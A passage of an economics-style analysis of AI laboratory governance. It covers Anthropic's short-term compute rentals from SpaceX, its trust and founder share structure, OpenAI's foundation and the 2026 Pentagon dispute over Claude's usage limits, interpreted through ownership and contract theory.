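The short-term capacity is also more expensive. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that $5.0 billion of its third-quarter compute came under short-term commitments and cost "significantly more" than comparable compute under multi-year contracts. That sum was about half of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure. It also almost exactly matches what SpaceX received from Customer B, although Anthropic does not name the supplier.

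Amazon and Google are each a supplier, investor, competitor and customer of Anthropic. According to the investment firm InterCapital, Amazon had invested $8 billion before April 2026, when it committed another $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion more if Anthropic reached certain milestones. A supplier with a share in its customer's profits has less to gain from hold-up. If it owned 15 per cent of the laboratory and extracted an extra $10 million, it would lose $1.5 million of that through its own shares. Such a stake does not necessarily bring control, since Anthropic's strategic partners mostly hold non-voting shares.

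A laboratory can also protect itself by renting from several suppliers. Suppose its research is worth 100 with all its chips, the value rises with the square root of the number of chips, and the chips would earn nothing elsewhere. If one supplier provides all the chips, it can threaten to stop everything and expect half of the 100. If four suppliers provide a quarter each, the laboratory can still produce 86.6 without any one of them. Each can then threaten a loss of only 13.4 and expect half of that, 6.7. In total, the suppliers get about 27 and the laboratory keeps about 73. If the suppliers act together, they can demand 50 again.

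This works only if the laboratory can use every supplier's chips. According to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*, Anthropic has built software that distributes its work across Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, partly to depend less on any single supplier. Supporting four kinds of chip takes engineers' time and probably makes some models run less well. The laboratory in the worked model also had a reason to accept these drawbacks.

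Having several suppliers limits the loss if one takes back its compute, but in a shortage the others may have none left to rent out. Even Google, which designs its own chips and sells capacity to Anthropic, is renting 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX.

Anthropic is therefore arranging some capacity of its own. In a programme it calls Anthropic Direct, partners provide the land, power and buildings and run the data centres, while Anthropic leases the chips. It secures the sites early and chooses the chips later, when it knows better what it needs. UA.News puts the lease payments at $125.2 billion over five years. Anthropic will not own the chips, and the lessors will decide what happens to them after the leases end. During the leases, however, no competitor shares the site or can reclaim the chips for its own models. Anthropic says the programme will let it replace short-term compute with cheaper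 long-term capacity, so Cape Fear Advisors assumes that the SpaceX agreements would be the first Anthropic gave up.

### Ninety days and the pace of progress

How much protection 90 days' notice provides depends on how fast models improve and how long replacement chips take to arrive. METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. In January 2026 METR estimated that this horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, the fastest rate it has given. In June Anthropic estimated a doubling roughly every four months. A 90-day notice period is therefore about one doubling at METR's rate and three quarters of one at Anthropic's. If a model could do 16-hour tasks when SpaceX gave notice, a model at the end of the period could do tasks of about 32 hours, or about 27 hours at the slower rate.

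Replacing the chips usually takes longer. SpaceX started running the first part of Colossus in 122 days, using the shell of an existing factory, and the first part of Colossus II in 91 days. It says the industry usually takes about two years to build a new 100-megawatt data centre, a third of the size of Colossus 1. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Anthropic and AMD announced their agreement on 22 July 2026 and expect the first gigawatt in the first half of 2027, 163 to 343 days later.

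| Interval | Days | Growth in time horizon, doubling every 89 days | Growth in time horizon, doubling every four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's notice period | 90 | 2 times | 1.7 times |
| First part of Colossus | 122 | 2.6 times | 2 times |
| First gigawatt from AMD, at the latest | 343 | 14 times | 7 times |
| A new 100-megawatt data centre | About 730 | About 290 times | About 64 times |

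The table shows that a laboratory that started looking for new chips only when it received notice could miss several generations of models. The gap would widen in a takeoff. If the horizon doubled every month, it would grow eightfold during the 90 days alone. The larger figures in the table are not forecasts. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours with its current tasks, and the best models have already reached that point. A longer horizon also does not make a model worth proportionally more.

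Anthropic has already contracted for other capacity that could replace SpaceX's chips, due in 2027 and later, but some of it is uncertain. Cape Fear Advisors calculates from the filing of 2 November that about $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments are either terminable or conditional, for example on a supplier finding finance or premises, and that Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of this by September 2027. SpaceX could reclaim its chips between April and June. Musk wrote in October that debt markets had almost closed to companies that rely on AI data centres for their income. If he is right, some of the replacements may come late or not at all, and Anthropic would have more reason to keep renting from SpaceX.

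Because of the initial periods, SpaceX could not lawfully take back any of the chips on notice for at least 157 days after it filed its prospectus. From the spring of 2027, it will be able to do so on 90 days' notice under both agreements. Anthropic would therefore have more time to prepare if a takeoff began in December 2026 than if it began the following summer.

Anthropic could try to buy a longer notice period. If SpaceX had to give a year's notice instead of 90 days, Anthropic would keep the chips at the old rent for about nine months longer. If a takeoff doubled the market rent, that would save Anthropic about $28 billion. If both sides thought the chance of a takeoff was one in ten, the extra time would be worth about $2.8 billion in advance. But if SpaceX also required a year's notice from Anthropic, a slump that halved the market rent would cost Anthropic about $14 billion over the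 same nine months.

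## Anthropic's trust and founder share, and OpenAI's foundation

Anthropic would still own Claude's weights if SpaceX took its chips back. But a company can use its residual control rights only through its directors and managers, so it matters who chooses them. A trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, and a charitable foundation appoints all of OpenAI's.

### Two special shares at Anthropic

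Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after a sale that raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026)). Investors paid $83 for each Class A share, which carries one vote. Class A shares can never hold more than 49.9 per cent of the votes in total, however many exist. Amazon and Google mainly hold Class N shares, which have the same claim on profits but generally no vote.

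A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds the other 50.1 per cent through a single Class F share, which has no claim on profits. Each remaining founder has an equal say in how the share votes, according to Financial Express's account of the revised prospectus, so four of the seven can decide any general shareholder vote. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, adds that if no majority of the founders agrees, the share votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares, so the public shareholders would decide.

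A single Class T share lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect and remove four of the seven directors. This share also carries no claim on profits. The trustees have no financial interest in the company, and four of their five seats were filled in October. The chair, Neil Shah, runs a global health charity. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs.

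Anthropic's trust is much older than its founders' share. Anthropic explained in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose, allows directors to consider the public but does not make them accountable to it. The trust was meant to supply that accountability. It could at first elect one of five directors, then two and later three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The first draft of the prospectus did not include the founders' share, according to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). In August 2026 The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before.

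The two shares give power over different things. Under Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, the board has to approve a merger, a charter change or a sale of nearly all the company's assets before shareholders vote on it. The founders can block such a proposal but cannot pass one without the board's approval. The founders also elect the other three directors. The board can normally decide to license the weights to a partner or train a new model without a shareholder vote, and in practice it leaves most such decisions to the chief executive, Dario Amodei.

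The trust cannot directly dismiss Amodei, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* It would have to persuade its four directors to dismiss him or replace them with people who would. It also has no role in daily management. Before the listing, Anthropic's charter gave it one right that directly concerned the weights. Anthropic had to notify the trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by loops (2026) on the forum LessWrong. The trust could then try to stop the transfer through its directors.

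The same post shows how the trust can lose influence by leaving a seat empty. A director resigned in May 2026, and by early October the trust had not replaced him. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, including Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. The charter let the chief executive break ties unless he had a conflict of interest. So for some months the trust's directors could not have outvoted the others on most questions, although the trust was entitled to a majority. If the charter now in force has the same rule, another empty trust seat would have the same effect.

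### What happens as the founders leave

The Class F share has no expiry date, but it ends after 90 days with fewer than three founders at the company. Until then, its 50.1 per cent of the vote does not shrink as founders leave. If only three remained, two of them could decide how to cast all of those votes.

Founders can also sell or give away most of their stock without losing this vote. Financial Express lists about 240 million shares for each founder, including some options and shares that Amodei votes for others. At the offer price, 240 million shares are worth about $20 billion. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 per cent.

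When the Class F share ends, the Class A shareholders will elect the directors whom the trust does not choose. The board will then divide into three groups serving three-year terms, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. A buyer of most of the Class A shares would need several annual elections to replace all of those directors, and the trust would still choose the majority. For this reason thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have gone. The Class T share has no expiry date, but under the prospectus the trust could lose it. Even if it passed to somebody with no commitment to Anthropic's mission, provisions on the company's public benefit purpose would still bind the directors.

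### Can founders and employees overrule the trust?

The claim that they can comes from thezvi, who lists it among the main findings of a close reading of the prospectus. It depends on Class E shares, which Anthropic issues to employees other than the founders and which carry no right to profits. According to thezvi, employees receive these shares almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity, and the shares expire when the Class F share does.

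The summary on the cover of Anthropic's prospectus limits Class E to votes on "certain limited matters", which it does not list, and mentions no power to override the trust, so it does not confirm the claim. The earlier charter included no such power. As loops reads it, converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of shareholders. Delaware law also generally gives a class of shares its own vote on a charter change that would harm its rights.

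The power could be in the trust agreement instead. When Anthropic introduced the trust, it described a failsafe that let a large enough majority of shareholders change the arrangement. The founders now have 50.1 per cent of the general votes, so they could block such a majority but not form one alone. A rule that also required the employees' agreement would fit thezvi's account. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic has published the trust agreement and the founders' agreement as exhibits 99.1 and 99.2 to the prospectus. Their text would settle the question, but the claim is plausible and unconfirmed until somebody points to the clause.

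If it is correct, Anthropic has written into its rules something like what OpenAI's staff achieved in 2023 by threatening to resign. The employees' vote differs from that threat in two ways. Staff gain votes by giving away their financial stake, so the vote goes to those with less to gain from a higher share price. They also lose their voting stock if they join a rival, Rijo reports, so they could not use it on a new employer's behalf.

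### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI has one body at the top instead of two. When its business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, the non-profit that had controlled it became the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation appoints all the company's directors and can replace them at any time. It received about 26 per cent of the shares, then worth around $130 billion, and a right to more if the share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. Unlike Anthropic's trust, it has a large financial interest in the company it controls.

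OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, not to oppose the plan. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, set out his conditions in a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's safety and security committee can require changes to a model, and can halt its release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board and can attend meetings of the company's board, but is not a member of it. OpenAI also promised to remain in California and to tell Bonta in advance about important changes to its governance. Delaware's attorney general obtained similar commitments.

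The memorandum is stricter than ordinary public benefit corporation law, which requires directors to balance several interests but does not specify how much weight to give each. Under that law, a director who approved a dangerous but profitable model could usually defend the decision as a reasonable balance. Under the memorandum she could not consider the profit at all, though this would depend on whether the decision was about safety.

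Only shareholders can sue a Delaware public benefit corporation for failing to balance its interests. In a listed company such as Anthropic, they must own at least 2 per cent of the shares or shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. State attorneys general can act against a charity's directors without owning a stake, but they depend on information from the charity and would probably act more slowly than the developers they supervise.

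OpenAI's foundation is a weaker check than its formal powers suggest, because nearly all its directors also sat on the company's board when the new structure began. Much the same people would have had to recognise any mistake the company's board made. The commitments to the attorneys general required the foundation to have at least two directors who were not on the company's board within a year.

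### The letter that Hart signed

Oliver Hart opposed OpenAI's original plan, which would have ended the non-profit's control and given it shares in the new company instead. In April 2025 he signed *Not For Private Gain*, an open letter to the two attorneys general from more than thirty people, including former OpenAI employees, the economist Joseph Stiglitz and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton.

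The letter relied mainly on charity law. OpenAI had told the public that a non-profit would control AGI so that AGI would benefit humanity. The signatories objected that the plan would replace directors who had a legal duty to that mission with directors who also had to consider shareholders, remove the limits on investors' profits, and take away much of the attorneys general's power to intervene. OpenAI's reason for the change was that investors wanted a simpler structure. The signatories replied that easier fundraising did not justify giving up safeguards meant to restrain the pursuit of money, and that a well-funded charity beside the company could not replace control over it.

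That last point is close to Hart's theory. If the non-profit could describe in advance every use of AGI it would want to prevent, it could sell control and forbid those uses by contract. Because it cannot, a list of promises would leave the most important decisions to whoever owned the company. Hart and Moore's model, however, is an argument against ownership by a body such as a charitable board, which contributes little research or capital. Hart's signature shows that he rejected the plan, but not how he would reconcile the two arguments.

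In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control. The October structure met the letter's central demand, and the memorandum restored an undivided duty to the mission on safety. But the restructuring removed the profit limits. Under the old rules, almost all the value above those limits would have gone to the non-profit. Now the foundation will receive about a quarter, plus anything it gains from its right to further shares.

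### Ownership by whoever cares most

Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak offered a better argument for mission ownership in *Government versus Private Ownership of Public Goods* (2001). They considered a project, such as a school, whose benefits people enjoy whether or not they own it. They concluded that the party that values the benefits most should own the project, even if the other party's investment is more important.

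Suppose a charity values each unit of safety in an AI model at 3 and an investor values it at 1, so a unit is worth 4 to them together. Either can do work that adds a unit. If they fall out, the owner finishes the model alone, keeping all the safety its own work added but only half of what the other's work added. Both still benefit from the safety that remains.

When the charity owns the model and the investor adds a unit, failure to agree would leave half the unit, worth 1.5 to the charity and 0.5 to the investor. Agreement saves the other half, worth 2 to them together. They split that gain equally, so the investor's return is 0.5 plus 1, or 1.5. The same steps give the other returns.

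| Owner | Charity's return on a unit it adds | Investor's return on a unit it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Charity | 3 | 1.5 |
| Investor | 2.5 | 1 |

The investor and the charity both have more reason to invest if the charity owns the model. An investor who owns it gains little from making it safer, because the charity benefits from the improvement even if the two never reach an agreement. In Hart and Moore's models, by contrast, giving one party ownership usually weakens the other's incentive to invest.

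OpenAI's structure fits this result if the foundation cares more about the mission than the shareholders do. The theory also assumes that the owner can produce something alone. If neither side could produce any safety without the other, each would get 2 per unit no matter who owned the model. The foundation was in roughly that position in 2023, when nearly all the staff threatened to leave.

Anthropic's structure is harder to justify on these grounds, since it divides control between two bodies that both claim to protect the same mission. The prospectus, quoted by KSL, calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards" of that mission. The trustees have no shares to distract them from it, but they joined recently and have not spent years building the company. Besley and Ghatak assume that everyone knows who values the benefits most. Dividing control may make sense for Anthropic because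 nobody knows who will still care most about the mission in ten years.

### Softer incentives

A second theory explains why a founder who cares about money might still choose a non-profit. In *Not-for-Profit Entrepreneurs* (2001), Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer considered goods whose quality buyers cannot verify, such as care for the elderly. The owner of an ordinary firm can lower quality and keep the savings. A non-profit cannot pay out its surplus, so its head can benefit from such savings only indirectly, for example through a better office.

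Suppose cutting corners would save an organization 10, and its head would give up 6 to avoid the guilt and the damage to her reputation. An ordinary owner keeps the 10, so she cuts corners. The head of a non-profit has to spend the savings inside the organization. If that is worth only half as much to her as cash, she gains 5, which is less than 6, so she doesn't cut corners. Customers and donors who understand this will trust her more, which may make a non-profit worth founding even for somebody who isn't especially generous.

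Safety testing is hard for outsiders to verify, so AI laboratories are a natural case for weak profit incentives. Anthropic's trustees have the weakest, because they gain nothing from a higher share price. OpenAI's foundation cannot pay profits to its directors, but it has more to spend on its causes when the company's value rises. A foundation that valued its grants highly enough could be almost as eager for growth as an investor.

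The founders' pledges have a similar but weaker effect. If cutting a safety test raised Anthropic's value by 1 per cent, a founder's $20 billion stake would gain $200 million. Under the pledge he would keep $40 million and give away $160 million. If he valued a dollar given away half as much as a dollar kept, the gain would be worth $120 million to him. That would still tempt most people, so the pledge does not make the trust redundant.

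### Amoral drift

In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), Hart and Luigi Zingales describe how a company can abandon ethical practices that most of its shareholders support, which they call amoral drift. Suppose a company's shares are worth 100 if it keeps an expensive safety practice and 110 without it. Most shareholders would vote to keep the practice, because they think the harm to others from dropping it outweighs the gain of 10. A bidder then offers 105 a share. Each small shareholder knows that her decision will almost certainly not determine whether the bid succeeds, so she does not feel responsible for the result and sells. If enough others do the same, the bidder takes control and drops the practice. In a vote she would choose to keep it, because her vote matters only if it decides the outcome, and then she would feel responsible.

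Anthropic and OpenAI have largely closed this route. A bidder who bought every Class A share in Anthropic would still have only 49.9 per cent of the votes and no say over four of the directors. At OpenAI, the foundation appoints the board no matter who owns the other shares. But Hart and Zingales would prefer to let shareholders vote on company policy, and at Anthropic public shareholders would normally lose any vote in which the founders disagreed with them. The structure protects against amoral investors but also gives little influence to investors who want Anthropic to be more careful than its founders do.

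Drift can also come from people who need not own shares. The Harvard Law Review chapter on OpenAI attributes it to staff and suppliers whom a laboratory cannot do without. Anthropic's compute contracts add further pressure. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports commitments of about $895.4 billion, of which $69.8 billion falls due within twelve months. The total is about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, although Anthropic could cancel some of the commitments. The company has to keep growing to pay for them, which a board that wanted to slow down would have to consider.

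Anthropic could afford a short pause. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the sale of shares brought in about $79.4 billion more. The total is three times what falls due in the first year, even before any revenue. In a statement on the day of the listing, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to make training and deployment safe, and argued that more money made the promise easier to keep. That is true of a pause of several months, but a pause of several years would be much harder to reconcile with the contracts.

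### Protection or delay

Defenders of divided control argue that a mission is safer if no single group can abandon it. At Anthropic, both the founders and the board, most of whose members the trust elects, would have to agree to a sale of the company. If each group had a 30 per cent chance of approving a reckless sale, and the two judged independently, both would approve it only 9 per cent of the time. Critics argue that the same requirement delays good decisions. If each group, again judging independently, had an 80 per cent chance of approving a necessary and urgent step in time, both would do so only 64 per cent of the time.

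Hart and Moore's result on mutual vetoes supports the critics, since people invest less when others can block the use of what they build. But investors do not seem very worried. They paid a record sum for Anthropic shares that carry almost no power, perhaps because they expect the trust to use its own power rarely. That would help Anthropic's finances, but it would also raise doubts about whether the trust is an effective check on the company.

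Much of the disagreement comes from treating all urgent decisions alike. No arrangement at either company stops the chief executive from acting quickly. Amodei could pause or continue a training run today without asking the trustees. Correcting him would take longer. The trustees would have to agree that he was wrong and, if their directors disagreed, find new ones. The directors would then have to meet, dismiss him and choose a successor whom the staff would accept. OpenAI's directors skipped the early steps in 2023 and dismissed Altman in a day, but they failed to install a successor whom the staff would accept. Divided control at Anthropic therefore favours whatever the managers are already doing, which protects the mission if they are more cautious than the trust and endangers it if they are less cautious.

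OpenAI's safety committee has a more useful power for emergencies, because it can halt a release without replacing anyone. It cannot order a release, so using this power mistakenly would waste time and money but would not put a dangerous model on the market. The committee's power over models that OpenAI keeps for its own research is less clear. The memorandum lets it review how models are developed, but its explicit power to halt concerns releases, and an internal model that speeds up research might never be released.

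The committee and the trust can act only on problems they know about. Only one of Anthropic's four sitting trustees is a scientist, and thezvi regards the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. To overrule the managers, the trustees would probably have to rely on evidence from the managers themselves. Anthropic has agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company. If those evaluators could report directly to the trustees, the trust would have a better chance of acting in time.

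## The Pentagon and Anthropic: what a state can do to an owner who refuses

Anthropic's founders and trustees decide who runs the company, but a government can restrict what any of them does with Claude. In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tried to do so by excluding Anthropic from its supply chain after the company refused to let the military use Claude for two purposes. Two federal courts have since reached opposite results under different laws.

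### What the contract allowed

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin, sets out the undisputed facts. From March 2025 the Pentagon had access to Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Those companies had accepted a usage policy looser than Anthropic's commercial one. By January 2026 the policy allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person deciding.

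These limits caused no trouble for two years. The department gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 the two signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

Only the contract limited how the military could use Anthropic's model. Once Anthropic had supplied a version, it could not see the military's queries, change the model or switch it off. If the military had broken the policy, Anthropic would probably not have found out. The Pentagon therefore had actual control over every version it had received, as Microsoft does over its copies of OpenAI's weights, while Anthropic had a legal right to forbid two uses.

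### "All lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude for "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered his officials to put a similar clause in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. Amodei defended them in writing to the department, saying that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible in surveillance. He offered to help the department move to another supplier. Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg, in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026), attribute part of this firmness to Anthropic's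 governing structure, which makes it hard to justify a controversial contract by its revenue.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He said that the department had many other suppliers and that none of them would ever hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until five o'clock on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk. He might instead use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Lin later remarked that these threats contradict each other, because using the Act would imply that Anthropic is essential to national security, while the designation would imply that it is a danger.

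Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The Pentagon would keep using Claude for up to six months. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. The following morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him new contract language, saying they were "very close".

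### The gap that each side claimed

The existing terms prohibited autonomous weapons and mass surveillance but left other questions open. The parties had no agreement for the new platform, a term like "mass surveillance" is open to dispute, and the military might need an exception in the middle of an operation. Michael declared in court that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them for permission in such a case. He had earlier described this as a demand for an "approval role" in military operations. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for anything beyond the usage policy.

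A clause allowing all lawful uses in effect gives the customer the residual control rights over its copy of the model. Anthropic wanted to keep those rights for two kinds of use, including where the law was silent. On surveillance, the main dispute was over uses the law had not caught up with. Anthropic proposed to govern them by contract, while the Pentagon proposed to rely on its own judgement until Congress or a court intervened.

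The Pentagon's worry was a form of hold-up. Suppose the military has built Claude into a system and needs to use it in battle in a way the contract forbids. If replacing Claude would take months, the military has almost no alternative, and Anthropic could do great damage just by refusing. An Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in one operation, in a conversation with a military software supplier. But Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and Michael identified no step that Anthropic took to stop it. The danger was also smaller than it looked, because Anthropic could not switch off a model the military was already running and could only withhold the next one.

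### Two designations and two rulings

The department relied on two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. Section 3252 of the military code concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a sensitive system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 concerns the risk that "any person" will sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it.

Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public, which the First Amendment forbids, and that they had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet section 3252's definition of a supply-chain risk, and that the section did not let Hegseth stop military contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. By then the government had backed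 away from its claim that Anthropic had a hidden way into deployed models.

The D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the designation under the 2018 Act on 25 September, by two votes to one. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the law applies to what a supplier does, whatever its motives.

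The two courts drew different conclusions from much the same evidence. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. This is apparently the incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that Lin discounted, because the agency had been using the commercial version and Anthropic had helped solve the problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the majority also relied on Anthropic's power to train new versions. That reasoning is sounder than the claim about hidden access, since a customer that wants better models depends on whoever trains them, but it applies to every AI supplier. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 Act also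 requires malicious intent.

The exclusion covers only work for the Defense Department. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The court had not answered two days later, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, predicted that it would probably take the case because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The exclusion remains in force unless the full court takes the case or the Supreme Court intervenes. The government's appeal against Lin's March order was on hold in another court, pending the result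 in Washington.

Neither side has softened its position. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply-chain risk because its terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The restrictions he described are much broader than the two limits Anthropic insisted on in the negotiations. The same article cites a CNBC report that the military used Claude in the war with Iran even after the talks collapsed.

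### Customer, regulator and sovereign

A government can put pressure on an owner in three ways, and the Pentagon used or threatened all of them.

| Power | What the government does | What the owner keeps | Anthropic in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Stops buying | Everything except the sales | Nobody disputed this right |
| Regulator | Limits uses, buyers or exports | Ownership and the remaining market | A court blocked one designation and another upheld the other |
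| Sovereign | Compels supply or takes the asset | A claim to payment | Hegseth threatened it but did not act |

As a customer, the government has the same power to withdraw as a private partner such as SpaceX. Lin's (2026) order of 26 March left the Pentagon free to move to other AI companies. That alone would hardly have hurt Anthropic, because the agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, less than 0.2 per cent of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate.

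Hegseth's announcement was a much greater threat because it affected everyone who sells to the military. Anthropic feared losing several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, and more than a hundred corporate customers contacted it with concerns. Lin called this an exercise of sovereign power rather than a buyer's contractual power, but in economic terms it was regulation. Anthropic still owned Claude and could sell it, but to fewer customers. Grossman and Hart's definition of ownership allows such limits.

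Export controls work the same way. The Commerce Department can require a company to get a licence before sending goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. In January 2025 it extended this requirement to the weights of the most advanced unpublished models, but in May it said it would withdraw the rule. It can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without first publishing a rule. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, and Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion. A laboratory under such an order would keep its weights, but officials would decide whether it could place a copy in a foreign data centre or serve a foreign partner. In a takeoff, this may be the quickest way for a government to intervene, because the government would not have to run anything itself.

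Requisition goes further, but the Defense Production Act gives the government less power to requisition than Hegseth's threat implied. The Act's power to seize property lapsed in 1953. The president can still require companies to accept orders needed for national defence and to fill them before others, but Commerce Department rules let a company refuse such an order if the buyer will not accept its regular terms of sale, or if it does not supply the item. Anthropic could have argued that a usage policy is a term of sale, and the government could have replied that Claude is the same product with or without the policy, but no court has ruled on the question.

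Even a valid order might achieve little if the limits were trained into the weights as well as written into the contract. Somebody would have to retrain the model to remove them, and the government cannot requisition what Anthropic's researchers know. Nor can a president take over a company at will. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from running the steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorised it, and the Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. But the threat of compulsion can still change a bargain. If the government could compel delivery for 10, an owner could not insist on 50, and a company that expected this would have less reason to build the model.

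### When a government should own a service

*The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), by Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, examines whether a government should provide a service itself or buy it from a private contractor. Its main example is prisons. A contract can specify the number of cells and meals, but a private operator can save money by hiring less experienced guards, and no contract can fully describe the violence that may follow.

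In their model, the person who runs a service can look for ways to improve it and for ways to cut its cost, which also lower its quality. The contract covers neither. A private owner can cut costs without asking and keeps the savings. If she finds an improvement, she must negotiate a higher price with the government and gets half of the gain. A manager employed by the government needs permission for both, and the government could carry out some of her ideas without her, so she gets less than an owner would.

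Suppose a laboratory can find a shortcut in safety testing that costs 4 to devise, saves 10 and does harm worth 9. It can also develop a better safety method that costs 7 and is worth 20 to the government. A private laboratory does both because it receives 10 from each. The shortcut loses 3 overall and the method gains 13, so the total is 10. Now suppose the government owns the laboratory and could get half of any gain without the manager. The government and the manager split the other half equally, so she gets a quarter. She would receive 0.25 from the shortcut, which gains only 1 after subtracting the harm, and 5 from the method. Neither amount covers the cost of the work, so she does neither and the total is 0.

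| Harm from the shortcut | Value of the safety method | Total if private | Total if government-owned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 16 | 0 |
| 9 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| 9 | 12 | −3 | 0 |

In the last row, half the value of the method no longer covers its cost, so the private laboratory takes only the shortcut. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny conclude that the case for government ownership is strong when cost-cutting seriously harms quality that no contract can protect, and when improvements matter little. Corruption in government purchasing strengthens that case. The case for buying from a private owner is stronger when competition or a contract can protect quality, when improvements matter a lot, and when governments hand out jobs as political favours.

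### Safety work in a frontier laboratory

Much of a laboratory's safety work is hard to secure by contract. A contract can require a model to pass a given test, but it cannot ensure that the staff keep looking for other problems. Competition gives limited protection, because much of the harm from an unsafe model could fall on people who never bought it.

The danger may be greater than in the model, which assumes that the government sees the shortcut. If the shortcut did harm worth 40, a government that saw it would pay the laboratory to drop it. Dropping it would save 30 overall, so with an equal split the laboratory would get 25, which is the 10 it gave up plus half of the 30. It would be paid this for abandoning something it should never have devised. If the government did not see the shortcut, the laboratory would use it, and the total with the better safety method would be −21. This risk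 is the best argument for state ownership, because a manager on a government salary could also hide a shortcut but would not keep the savings. Supporters can add that elected officials should control a technology that may decide wars, which was also Hegseth's argument against Anthropic's limits.

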